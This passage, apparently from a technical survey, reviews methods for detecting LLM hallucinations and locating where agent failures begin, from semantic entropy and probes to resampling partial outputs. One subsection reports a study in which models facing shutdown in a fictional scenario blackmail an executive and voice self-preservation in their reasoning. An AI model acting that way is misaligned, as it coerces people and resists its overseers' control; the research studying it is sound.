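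Training may make this kind of agreement more common. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, drew ten replies to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. After alignment training, all ten replies fell into a single group for 40% of the questions, compared with about 1% or less for models without that training. Semantic entropy gives all of these single-group questions the same score, so its AUROC on them is exactly 0.5. The effect was much smaller in a separate comparison of training stages, where the share rose from 0% to 4.0%, mostly when the model trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

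Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, found even more agreement on wrong answers. They tested four models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, on seven sets of questions, usually with ten replies per question at temperature 1. Depending on the set, 39% to 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations had only one group of replies and so zero entropy. The share was lowest for ambiguous questions and highest for summaries of fictional financial texts full of similar names and figures.

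The table shows AUROC for GPT-5.4. The middle column measures spread directly from the similarities between replies, without sorting them into groups. The last column uses token probabilities.

| Task | Semantic entropy | Spread without groups | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 |
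| Questions that combine several facts | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 |
| Questions about long documents (30 cases) | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 |
| Reading handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 |

Semantic entropy was close to chance on four of the seven tasks. Some of this failure probably comes from how Pawar and colleagues grouped replies, which was by the similarity of their embeddings. A summary that credits one company with another's revenue is almost identical to a correct one, and two readings of a cheque that differ by a digit are almost identical to each other. On both tasks, the score without groups did far better, so GPT-5.4's replies must have varied in a way related to its errors. But for GPT-4.1-mini, the same score was no better than chance on the summaries (0.468), so better grouping would not necessarily have helped there.

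Conversely, high entropy on the ambiguous questions doesn't mean an error. One question asks about the size of a criminal jury, which varies from place to place, so 6, 7, 12 and 15 all count as correct.

### How far token probabilities help

When all the replies agree, the model may still have given some of their tokens a low probability. Pawar and colleagues use this in a score called TopK, which adds two numbers. The first is the average entropy of the next-token probabilities, over up to five of the most likely tokens at each step. The second is how much the average log-probability of the chosen tokens varies between replies. For GPT-5.4, the service returned only one candidate per token, so TopK used only the variation between replies. Even so, TopK scored highest in six of the table's seven rows.

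Among questions whose replies all fell into one group, the median TopK score was higher for hallucinations than for other answers on six of the seven sets. But between 21% and 56% of the hallucinations, depending on the set, scored below the median for the other answers. If the score were uninformative, about 50% would fall there. So token probabilities helped considerably on some sets and not at all on others.

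The researchers also trained a classifier on both kinds of evidence. It scored best or tied for best in 11 of 26 comparisons, but it needs examples with known answers from the same kind of task. On every set of questions, the leading method's confidence interval overlapped that of at least one competitor, so the rankings are uncertain. Neither drawing more replies nor raising the temperature consistently improved detection.

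Another approach takes less compute because it needs only one reply. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* averages the entropy of the next-token probabilities over the whole text. Its trained version also uses the highest entropy values in the reply, because entropy can be high at one crucial token, such as the number in "Returns within 90 days", and low everywhere else. If the shop's log had stored token probabilities, the developer could calculate this score from the single conversation she started with. It would show where the model was uncertain, but that uncertainty might concern the wording rather than the facts, and the score would miss an error to which the model gave a high probability.

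### Long answers and reasoning

To apply the method to long answers, Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The researchers calculated the entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim, and averaged the result over that claim's questions. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

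Semantic entropy is the same whether the original claim is typical or rare. If two new answers agree with the claim and one differs, the groups are 3 and 1 and the entropy is 0.56. If the three new answers agree with one another and contradict the claim, the groups are again 3 and 1, so the entropy is also 0.56.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a different version of semantic entropy for long outputs. It draws 25 new outputs and sorts them by whether they support the original claim, contradict it or do neither. The original claim isn't counted among the 25, so the entropy can mislead anyone investigating a rare failure. If all 25 outputs contradict the claim, they form one group and the entropy is zero, just as if all 25 supported it. If 12 support the claim and 13 don't mention it, the entropy is high, at 0.69, although none of them disputes it. The developer would learn more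 from the three counts than from the entropy.

With reasoning models, the simplest approach is to compare only the final answers. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) does this to choose training examples for questions without known answers. It treats low entropy as a sign of reliability and accepts the majority answer, so an error the model repeats across samples could end up in the training data.

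Token-level entropy in a model's reasoning is harder to interpret. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that low entropy can mean the model has either settled on a sound solution or committed too early to a wrong one. High entropy may come from useful exploration or from confusion.

### Predicting the entropy from internal states

Drawing and comparing ten replies to every question takes a lot of computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) presents a way to estimate the score without sampling each time. A probe is a simple classifier whose input is a model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. To train one, researchers calculate semantic entropy in the usual way for a set of questions, label each question "high" or "low", and fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the hidden states.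 The probe can make its prediction before the model starts its answer.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* compares these probes with others trained directly on whether answers were right. The accuracy probes detected errors better on the kind of task they were trained on, but the entropy probes did better on new tasks. According to *SEReDeEP* (2025), which applies entropy probes to models that look up documents, the probes save time and lose only about 10% in precision.

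A probe trained to predict semantic entropy also misses persistent errors, because its training labels put them in the same class as confident correct answers. Probes trained on right and wrong answers can avoid this. Simhi and colleagues found that such probes detected confident errors almost as well as other errors, while methods based on certainty did much worse on confident errors. Raising the share of confident errors in the training data to 65% improved the results further. Both kinds of probe need access to the model's hidden states, so the developer could use one on an open model but not on a typical hosted one.

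## Does a repeated wrong answer mean the model lacks the right one?

A model can give the same wrong answer in every sample and still give the right one when the question is worded differently. Researchers combine greedy answers, sampled answers and changes to the prompt to find out which facts a model can produce at all. They say a model "knows" a fact if it gives the right answer often enough under the conditions they test.

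### Four categories from 170 answers

For *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) needed to find out which facts were new to Google's PaLM 2-S model before they trained it further. They asked the model each question with ten prompts, each starting with a different set of four solved examples of the same kind of question. For each prompt they took one greedy answer and 16 samples at temperature 0.5, for a total of 170 answers per question.

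| Category | Ten greedy answers | 160 sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All correct | Any result | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some correct | Any result | 23% |
| Weakly known | None correct | At least one correct | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36% |

The "maybe known" category comes from changing the prompt, not the decoding. Apart from numerical variation, greedy decoding gives one answer per prompt, so the ten greedy answers can differ only because the prompts contain different examples. With only one prompt, there would be no such category. When asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, the model answered "Belmopan" with some prompts and "Punta Gorda", which is correct, with others. For the "weakly known" facts, sampling found a right answer that greedy decoding had missed with all ten prompts.

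### What 160 wrong samples can rule out

If none of the 160 samples is correct, the 95% upper bound on the rate of correct answers, averaged over those ten prompts, is 1.9%. For any single prompt, with 16 samples, the bound is 17%. Other prompts could do much better. Even if 26% of all possible sets of examples led to the right answer every time, ten sets chosen at random would include none of them 5% of the time.

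The low temperature also makes an unlikely right answer even less likely to appear. Suppose the answer depends on one token with two options, and the right option has probability 5% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 its probability is 0.28%, and 160 samples would miss it 64% of the time, whereas at temperature 1 they would almost never miss it.

Some facts may also have been labeled "unknown" by mistake, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. When Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers marked wrong, six were paraphrases of the right answer and four were either more or less specific than the reference. If a model always words the right answer differently from the reference, all 170 attempts count as wrong.

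The "unknown" category did predict later behaviour. After further training on other questions, the models correctly answered at most 3.2% of the test questions in that category. But this figure also relies on exact matching, which could have missed the same paraphrases.

### Scattered and repeated wrong answers

The four categories don't record whether the wrong answers agree with one another. Fang and Tang (2025) added this distinction in *Decoding Knowledge in Large Language Models*. They asked 3,000 questions seven times each, once with greedy decoding and six times with sampling. A question with at least one correct answer falls into one of three "known" categories. The rest fall into three "unknown" categories according to how much the wrong answers agree.

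Their example question is which planet is the largest in the solar system, and the right answer is Jupiter. Suppose the greedy answer is "Saturn". If the samples are scattered over Mars, Venus and Earth, the fact is an "unconfident unknown". If all six samples are "Saturn", it is a "confident unknown", and if "Saturn" recurs among other answers, it falls in between. Because the prompt stayed the same, "maybe known" has a different meaning here. It means that the greedy answer is right but the samples vary, so the shares from the two schemes are not comparable.

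More accurate models had more "highly known" facts but also more "confident unknown" ones, and fewer facts in the uncertain categories. When Fang and Tang added the relevant fact to the prompt, uncertain answers became rarer, but "confident unknown" answers remained common. Missing information can't explain those errors, although exact matching may have marked some correct answers wrong.

Six identical wrong answers are weak evidence that the model lacks the right one, which could still have a probability of up to 39%. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) uses a stricter test, calling an error "self-consistent" only if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all mean the same thing as that answer. Fifteen such samples lower the bound to 18%, again for one prompt at one temperature.

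### Rewording the question

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) took factual questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly and retested them under 450 conditions. These combined 30 paraphrases, three instructions to give a short answer, and five decoding settings, which were greedy decoding and the four combinations of temperature 0.2 or 0.7 with top-p 0.80 or 0.95. A second version added an instruction that allowed the model to say "I don't know".

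A wrong answer is a "semantic illusion" if the model gives the right one under at least one condition. It is a "confabulation" if the model never gives the right answer and never expresses uncertainty. The first term comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People often answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. The table gives the share of each type of error with ten paraphrases.

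| Result across all conditions | Short-answer instructions only | "I don't know" also allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Right at least once (semantic illusion) | 62% | 64% |
| Never right, never uncertain (confabulation) | 36% | 4% |
| Never right, uncertain at least once | 2% | 32% |

More than 60% of the errors were therefore recoverable in this sense, but for a typical recoverable error, the right answer appeared for only 17% of the paraphrases with Gemma and 13% with Llama. Similarly, a single "I don't know" is enough to move an error into the last row, so the drop from 36% to 4% doesn't mean the models usually admitted uncertainty.

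Kim and colleagues report that about ten paraphrases are enough for stable labels, since labels from ten agreed well with labels from all 30 (Cohen's kappa was about 0.8). This shows that ten paraphrases are a good substitute for 30, but not that 30 are enough. If four of the 30 produce the right answer, a random ten will miss all four 18% of the time, and a 31st paraphrase might succeed where all 30 failed. Testing more conditions can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so Kim and colleagues treat the share of confabulations as an upper bound on the share of facts a model can't produce.

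Changing the decoding settings affected the labels less than the text. Llama's answers matched word for word across settings only 34% of the time, but their labels agreed 85% of the time. Some of that agreement is chance, since two unrelated sets of labels with the shares in the middle column would agree about half the time. Even so, a developer with a limited budget will probably learn more from ten paraphrases with greedy decoding, as Kim and colleagues recommend, than from one wording at ten settings.

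A paraphrase could also hint at the right answer. To check, the researchers compared the probability of the right answer after each paraphrase and after the original question. The differences centred on zero for both kinds of error, so the paraphrases did not generally contain hints. A slight change in probability can still reverse the order of two nearly tied answers, which may be how some paraphrases without hints recovered the right one.

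### Which errors can be detected and corrected?

Kim and colleagues then tried 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors, giving each method only the original question. The table shows the average results for the methods that rely on uncertainty, such as disagreement between samples.

| Type of error | Errors missed | Detected errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 35.6% | 29.5% |
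| Confabulation | 34.2% | 3.9% |
| Semantic illusion, "I don't know" allowed | 35.9% | 30.4% |
| Confabulation, "I don't know" allowed | 50.4% | 2.2% |

The detection results are uncertain, because miss rates varied between methods with standard deviations of 25 to 34 points. The gap in correction is much clearer, since methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations and the others corrected few or none. Among the uncertainty methods, those that read the model's internal states detected confabulations best, and those that looked for expressions of doubt in the text did worst.

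It may seem circular to define confabulations as errors that persist when the question is reworded and then find that they are hard to correct. Kim and colleagues reply that methods that don't reword anything also correct fewer confabulations than semantic illusions. This answers part of the objection, but confabulations may involve more obscure facts, which would make them harder to correct by any method. The gap remained even for methods with outside information.

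An audit of 91 papers on hallucination suggests that few researchers test whether a different wording, instruction or decoding setting would fix an error before they add information. Most of the papers that were followed to that stage and classed as needing outside knowledge or retraining had never run such a test.

### Two meanings of "confabulation"

In their work on semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for arbitrary errors, which change from draw to draw. Kim and colleagues use it for errors that persist under every condition, even if the wrong answer changes. The definitions therefore overlap, as the planet question shows.

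| Answers to the planet question | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "Saturn" under every condition | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| Mars, Venus or Earth, never Jupiter | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Sometimes "Saturn", sometimes "Jupiter" | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| Always "Saturn", but "Jupiter" after rewording | Not a confabulation | Semantic illusion |

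For Kim and colleagues, the third row assumes that the first answer was wrong. Semantic entropy is high for the second row and zero for the first, yet Kim and colleagues count both as confabulations, so a claim that a method detects confabulations can be true under one definition and false under the other.

### When a lucky guess looks like knowledge

All these schemes treat a single right answer as a sign of knowledge, but a model that guesses often enough will eventually be right. The table shows the chance of at least one correct guess if guesses are independent and every possible answer is equally likely.

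| Possible answers | 10 guesses | 160 guesses | 450 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 65% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 200 | 5% | 55% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 4.4% |

Real models repeat their most likely guesses, so their samples contain fewer different answers than the table assumes. But those guesses also tend to be common answers, which are right more often.

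The 2024 results for PaLM 2-S show signs of this problem. For questions about what type of music someone plays, 74% of the facts counted as known to some degree, but only 3% were "highly known". Guesses from a short list of genres would produce a similar pattern. Only 5% of facts about which country something is in were "unknown", compared with 53% of facts about people's birthplaces. Guessing may explain part of that difference, but it doesn't explain most of the right answers about countries, because 56% of the country facts were "highly known".

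A guessing baseline estimates how many right answers a model would get without knowing the fact. When the list of options is fixed, the baseline can be calculated directly. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) considers a question with five options, asked ten times, and puts the chance of guessing right all ten times at one in ten million. A random guesser would still be right at least once 89% of the time. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) applies a baseline to a whole test, in which six models answered questions about documents they had not seen. Guessing alone would get about 3% of the answers right, because some questions had only two options.

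Requiring the right answer in more samples rules out scattered guesses, but not a guess the model repeats. A model that always answers "London" when asked for a birthplace will be right in every sample for anyone born in London. An investigator can correct for this by comparing the model's answers about one person with the real birthplaces of others. If the answers match those almost as often as they match the person's own birthplace, the right answers are poor evidence of knowledge. Kim and colleagues report no guessing baseline, so some of their semantic illusions may be lucky guesses.

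The shop's developer has the same problem, because many shops allow 30 days for returns. In version A, the assistant gives the correct rule in 35% of replies, which might mean it has some information about the shop's policy. To check, she can ask the same question about several invented shops. If the assistant answers "30 days" about 35% of the time for those too, its correct answers about her shop are probably guesses.

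### Right answers that sampling does not reach

Some evidence suggests that models store facts that repeated sampling almost never produces. For *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues had three open models answer each of about 1,700 questions 1,000 times at temperature 1. They chose facts that are hard to guess, such as a person's spouse or a book's author. For 56% of the questions, every answer was wrong. They then added the right answer to the list and scored all the candidates with a probe of the model's internal states. For 9% of the questions, the probe scored the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model had never produced it.

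For example, Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a 76% probability as the maker of the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "BMW" near the bottom. The model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples, though it sometimes wrote "Volvo", which also counted as correct.

The probe's results also need to be compared with random guessing. With nine wrong answers on the list, random scores would put the right one first 10% of the time, so the finding is stronger for questions with many candidate answers. Recognising a supplied answer is also easier than producing it.

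A model can recall more facts when it reasons before answering. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., 2026) compared three models with reasoning on and off, drawing up to 100 answers per question. With reasoning on, more questions got at least one right answer. More varied guesses could have contributed to that, but guessing is a harder way to explain the result of another test, which replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The model's accuracy on single answers rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The phrase contains no facts, so the model must have been able to get the additional right answers from what it had already learned.

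Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the article text that preceded it. They counted a fact as known only if more than half of the model's gradable answers were right on each of four questions, two of which asked about the fact in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed the four-question test on roughly a quarter to a third. The preceding text might have helped a model infer some facts it had not stored, though the researchers tried to exclude guessable ones.

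Rewording can help with some questions and hurt with others while the average stays the same. This may be why Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing, in apparent conflict with Kim and colleagues. Calderon and colleagues compared overall results for two phrasings, whereas Kim and colleagues looked for any success among 30 phrasings of one question.

Changing only the decoding settings can show how often the right answer appears for a given prompt, but not whether the model has stored it. If the right answer never appears, rewording the prompt or letting the model reason first might still produce it. If it appears now and then, it may be a guess. The shop's developer can add the returns policy to the prompt and repeat the test. If the invented rule disappears, the assistant needed the policy in the prompt, whether or not it had stored it. If the rule keeps appearing,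 missing information isn't the cause.

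## Where in a long output does a failure begin?

A long output often goes wrong before the mistake is visible. One early choice, such as which document to read or which method to try, can make a later failure almost certain. The failure rate for whole outputs doesn't show which choice was responsible. To look for it, an investigator can cut a failed output at successive points and have the model generate the rest again many times from each one.

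### A wrong turn in one run out of twenty

Suppose the shop lets its assistant process returns. The assistant is now an agent, a model that works through a task in steps and uses tools such as a document search or a refund form. It looks up the order, reads a returns policy and decides whether to pay. In 5% of runs it opens an outdated policy, and 90% of those runs end in a wrong refund. The other runs go wrong 1% of the time. The overall failure rate is

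0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0545

or 5.45%. Runs with the old policy contribute 0.045 of this, so 83% of wrong refunds pass through that one choice. If the developer deleted the old document, the rate would fall to about 1%.

An agent that takes 56 steps, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal mistake at each, also fails in 5.45% of runs (1 − 0.999⁵⁶), but it has no single choice to fix. Counting failed runs doesn't distinguish the two agents.

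### Resampling from partial outputs

To find the wrong turn, the developer takes the log of a failed run and follows these steps:

1. Cut the run at a chosen point and keep everything before the cut exactly as it was.
2. Have the same model continue from there, say 100 times, at the reference setting and with a different seed each time.
3. Label the continuations and calculate the share that fail, with its bounds.
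4. Repeat this at other points and plot the share against the position of the cut.

A jump in the curve marks where failure became likely. For a run that opened the old policy, the results might look like this (the 99% is invented):

| Position of the cut | Continuations that fail |
|---|---|
| Before the first step | 5.45% |
| Just before the assistant chooses a document | 5.45% |
| Just after it opens the old policy | 90% |
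| Just after it promises the customer a refund | 99% |
| At the end | 100% |

If she resamples only from a point after the jump, about 90 of 100 continuations will fail, and she may call the wrong refund a modal failure. But a partial output acts as a longer prompt with its own failure rate, and customers' runs don't start with the old policy already open. So she also has to resample from the start, where about 1 in 18 runs fails the same way.

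The curve of a failed run has to rise, because it starts at the overall failure rate and ends at 100%. Averaged over all runs, including successful ones, the rate stays the same from one cut to the next. Opening the old policy raises a run's failure rate by 84.55 points in 5% of runs, and opening the right one lowers it by 4.45 points in the other 95%, so the changes cancel exactly. A jump is therefore expected in a run she picked because it failed. She needs curves from several failed runs to see whether they jump at the same choice. The 56-step agent's failed runs would each have a jump too, but at different steps.

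The height of a jump also depends on how rare the choice was. If the model makes a choice with probability q, and the failure rate is a after that choice and b after the alternatives, then

jump = a − [q × a + (1 − q) × b] = (1 − q) × (a − b)

If the assistant opened the old policy in 95% of runs instead of 5%, the jump would be only 4.45 points (from 85.55% to 90%), even though the document would do just as much harm. The curve of a modal failure can therefore start high and stay nearly flat. To find the cause, she has to compare continuations in which the assistant opened the old policy with continuations in which it didn't.

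### Committing to an answer in the first word

Some failures begin with the first token. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 and ChatGPT 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. Both models started with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time and gave an explanation afterwards. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave the factorization 13 × 745, which equals 9685.

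With greedy decoding, GPT-4 got 83% of the answers wrong and ChatGPT 60%. When asked about their own false claims in a new conversation, GPT-4 recognised 87% as false and ChatGPT 67%. (All the claims in this check were false, so a model that always answered "no" would also have scored well.) The models had apparently made up facts to fit an answer they had already given.

Sampling at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9 left the error rates similarly high, as we would expect if the wrong first word was also the more likely one. Asking the models to think step by step removed all the errors about senators and cut those about primes to 10% or less, although mistakes within the reasoning still led to further mistakes.

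### Forking tokens

A single token in the middle of a text can also change the outcome. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, call this a forking token. For each question, they started from one GPT-3.5 answer, usually the greedy one. At every position they tried each likely alternative token (up to ten, each with a probability of at least 5%), sampled 30 completions from it and recorded the final answers. They then used a statistical test to look for sudden changes in the mix of answers along the text.

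The test found at least one sudden change in 63% of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 43% on the MMLU knowledge test, 27% on GSM8K and none on a coin-flip puzzle. Each figure comes from about 30 questions.

In one example, the model had to name an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common final answer among continuations started before token 34. At that token, greedy decoding produced "Mia", the first name of an actress born in 1967, and almost every continuation from there ended with Mia Sara. The driving-test price leaked from an unlearned model in a similar way, because the rest of the answer became likely after one unlikely digit.

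Some forks were at tokens that look harmless. In one maths problem, the top answer changed from $3,528 to $504 depending on what followed "weekly consumption". In an example from *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026), a small Llama model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the birthday host out of the count. When two tokens are nearly tied at such a point, a rounding difference can also change the whole answer.

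Bigelow and colleagues' method may exaggerate some of the jumps, because it weights each completion by its probability. As with the weighted version of semantic entropy, this counts the probability twice, and one of the 30 completions can outweigh all the others. The 5% threshold excludes forks that start with a rarer token, and many tail failures begin that way.

### The risk of one random draw

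Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, measure how dangerous it is to sample at one particular position. Let R(x) be 1 if greedy decoding from the partial text x reaches the right answer, and 0 if it doesn't. The sampling risk is

risk(x) = R(x) − Σ p(v | x) × R(x, v)

where the sum covers the possible next tokens v. In other words, the software samples one token, returns to greedy decoding, and the risk is the expected loss of accuracy. If "20" has probability 0.7 and leads to the right answer, and all other tokens lead to wrong ones, the risk is 0.3.

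They applied this to 100 school maths solutions that Llama 3.1 8B had got right with greedy decoding, and looked at positions where the most likely token was a whole number. Some of these positions were very risky. In one problem about sports equipment, writing "20" as the price of the shoes led to the correct total of 115, while "30" led to 105. Risk tended to be high where the next-token entropy was high.

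All 100 greedy solutions were correct, so a random draw could only lower accuracy in this test. If a greedy solution were wrong, a draw at the right position might correct it, and the risk at that position would be negative. The measure is also a poor guide to the failure rate in normal use, where every token is sampled and later draws can cause or correct errors.

### Which sentences matter in a chain of reasoning

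With reasoning models, cutting the output between sentences is often more practical than cutting it between tokens. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) chose ten competition maths problems that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect solution and sampled 100 continuations from every sentence.

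Sentences in which the model made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step changed the final answers more than sentences in which it did calculations. The researchers measured this using only continuations in which the model replaced the sentence with one of a different meaning. This largely avoids the shrinking jump, because continuations that repeat the original choice no longer hide its effect.

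In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counted four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The share of correct continuations fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposed converting the number to decimal first. An older test, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer at once, missed this turning point because the model had not yet done the conversion.

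A solution averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so sampling 100 continuations from every sentence takes 14,400 continuations, or around 30 million tokens if each is half as long as the original. Bigelow and colleagues needed about a million tokens per answer. If the failure rate rises in one large jump, the developer can find the jump with far fewer tokens by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Seven halvings are enough for a run of 128 steps, and ten continuations at each will almost always distinguish a failure rate of 5.45% from one of 90%. Halving doesn't work if the rate rises gradually.

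A hint in the prompt can affect a model's answer gradually. In *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), a model answered multiple-choice questions whose prompts hinted at a wrong option. The researchers took 40 chains of reasoning that had followed the hint without mentioning it, then gave the same model longer and longer portions of each, with the hint removed from the prompt. The model chose the hinted answer more often as the portion grew, usually with no sharp jump at any one sentence.

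### Why one chain of reasoning is not enough

Macar and colleagues argue that a single chain of reasoning is not enough evidence of why a model did something, because the model could have written many others. They studied a fictional scenario in which a model learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. They took 20 chains that ended in blackmail from each of four models, and sampled 100 continuations per sentence.

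Many of these chains contained statements about self-preservation, which a reader might take for the motive. Removing one such sentence is a weak test, because the model may express the same idea later, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared in the later text. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after roughly one to four attempts, and the rate of blackmail barely changed. Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove and had a larger effect on that rate.

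Part of that larger effect comes from the method, which keeps only continuations where nothing like the removed sentence reappears. A continuation that never returns to a blackmail plan will seldom end in blackmail, whatever effect the original sentence had. The result for self-preservation is more convincing, because the same filter should have exaggerated that effect too.

The researchers also inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to stop. Sentences written by hand, or copied from another model or another chain, had almost no effect on the final decision. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. The handwritten sentences changed the next few lines nearly as often as the model's own did (65% versus 67%), so the models seem to have returned to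 their earlier reasoning afterwards.

An investigator who edits a partial output may end up measuring the model's reaction to unfamiliar text. Models can sometimes tell that text has been inserted. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, identified 9% to 35% of inserted passages that contradicted its preferences, with no false alarms. Deleting a step causes a similar problem, so *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) recommends resampling the step instead.

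### Curves for coding agents

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents succeeded from different points in their attempts to fix real software bugs. An agent based on Qwen3.6-27B tried each of 150 tasks eight times at temperature 0.7. For 47 failed runs, the researchers restored the files to their state after selected steps and let the agent continue from there.

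In 17 of the 47 runs, a single drop accounted for at least half of the total loss in the success rate. In the rest, the loss was spread over several steps. The largest drop came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit to the code. In one run, the success rate fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 at a harmless file search, just after the agent had wrongly decided that the bug was in a different part of the program.

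Reading the log is a poor substitute for this test. Four OpenAI models read the failed runs and tried to name the first mistake, but only 7 of their 188 answers matched the step with the largest drop. That comparison is harsh, since the researchers' own procedure found the exact step in only 28% of simulated repeats. But they also tested 95 of the named steps directly, and at 64 of them the measured success rate didn't fall at all. (With as few as 16 continuations on each side, a small drop could easily go unnoticed.)

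Each curve took an average of 331 continuations, even though the researchers sampled heavily only around the largest drops. Continuations could use only the steps left from the original limit of 100, and 31% of them ran out of steps, so some late drops reflect the limit rather than a mistake.

These results don't cover rare failures, because the researchers used only tasks that the agent solved in two to six of its eight attempts. A task with the refund agent's failure rate would have had about a 7% chance of being included. According to Shen and colleagues, when a failed run is a rare draw, most continuations succeed until late in the run.

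### Comparing a change with an ordinary rerun

A failed run may succeed on a second try even if nobody corrects it. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested this in a simulated back office for an online shop. They asked 13 models to repair 62 failed runs by changing one action. They also ran a control in which the agent repeated its original action at the same step and then continued. When they picked the step at random and changed nothing, 27.7% of the reruns succeeded, so a correction followed by a similar success rate may have had no effect.

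One corrected rerun and one control rerun are too few to compare. If each succeeds half the time, the corrected rerun will succeed and the control will fail in a quarter of pairs by chance. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which trains coding agents on such pairs, warns that a single pair doesn't establish what an action caused.

Resampling an early step also redraws every later one, so a step that had nothing to do with the failure can seem to have caused it. Rerunning the refund agent from any step before it chooses a document lowers the failure rate from the observed 100% to 5.45%. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) therefore attributes the failure to the latest step at which resampling still makes a statistically significant difference.

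This rule can place the start of a failure too late. After the agent opens the old policy, 10% of continuations still succeed, and with 100 draws that is significantly different from none. The rule would therefore identify a later step instead of the choice of document. Looking for the largest jump avoids this error. Shah tested the rule on small artificial examples with known causes, but not on a case with partial recovery like this one.

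### Tool results that cannot be replayed

A developer can resample ordinary text using only the text so far, but an agent's next step also depends on what its tools return. If the developer changes an early action, the tool results in the log may no longer match the agent's new actions. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) tested this with agents that use websites. After the researchers ruled out the agent's original first action, the new and old runs chose the same next action only 28% of the time, and the pages they reached had a word overlap of 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1.

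Conversations have the same problem. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of the model's replies and then replays the user's recorded messages. If the shop's assistant had told the customer she had 30 days to return her order instead of 90, she might never have written her next message, "Great, I'll send them back in two months."

To continue a run, the developer has to restore the files, databases and web pages as they were at the cut. Canale and Soulis could restore them exactly, because their simulated shop always responds to the same actions in the same way. Shen and colleagues re-ran the recorded commands and kept only the 70 of 94 runs whose results matched. They excluded the other 24, which had printed values that change every time, such as random codes, because continuing from a different state would have measured a different history.

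Some actions aren't safe to repeat. A hundred continuations of the refund agent could send a hundred payments, so the developer needs a test copy of the shop's systems. Without one, she can still cut the log just before a step and sample only the agent's next action, without carrying it out. This shows how often the agent chooses the old policy at that point (5% in the example), but not how often that choice leads to a wrong refund.
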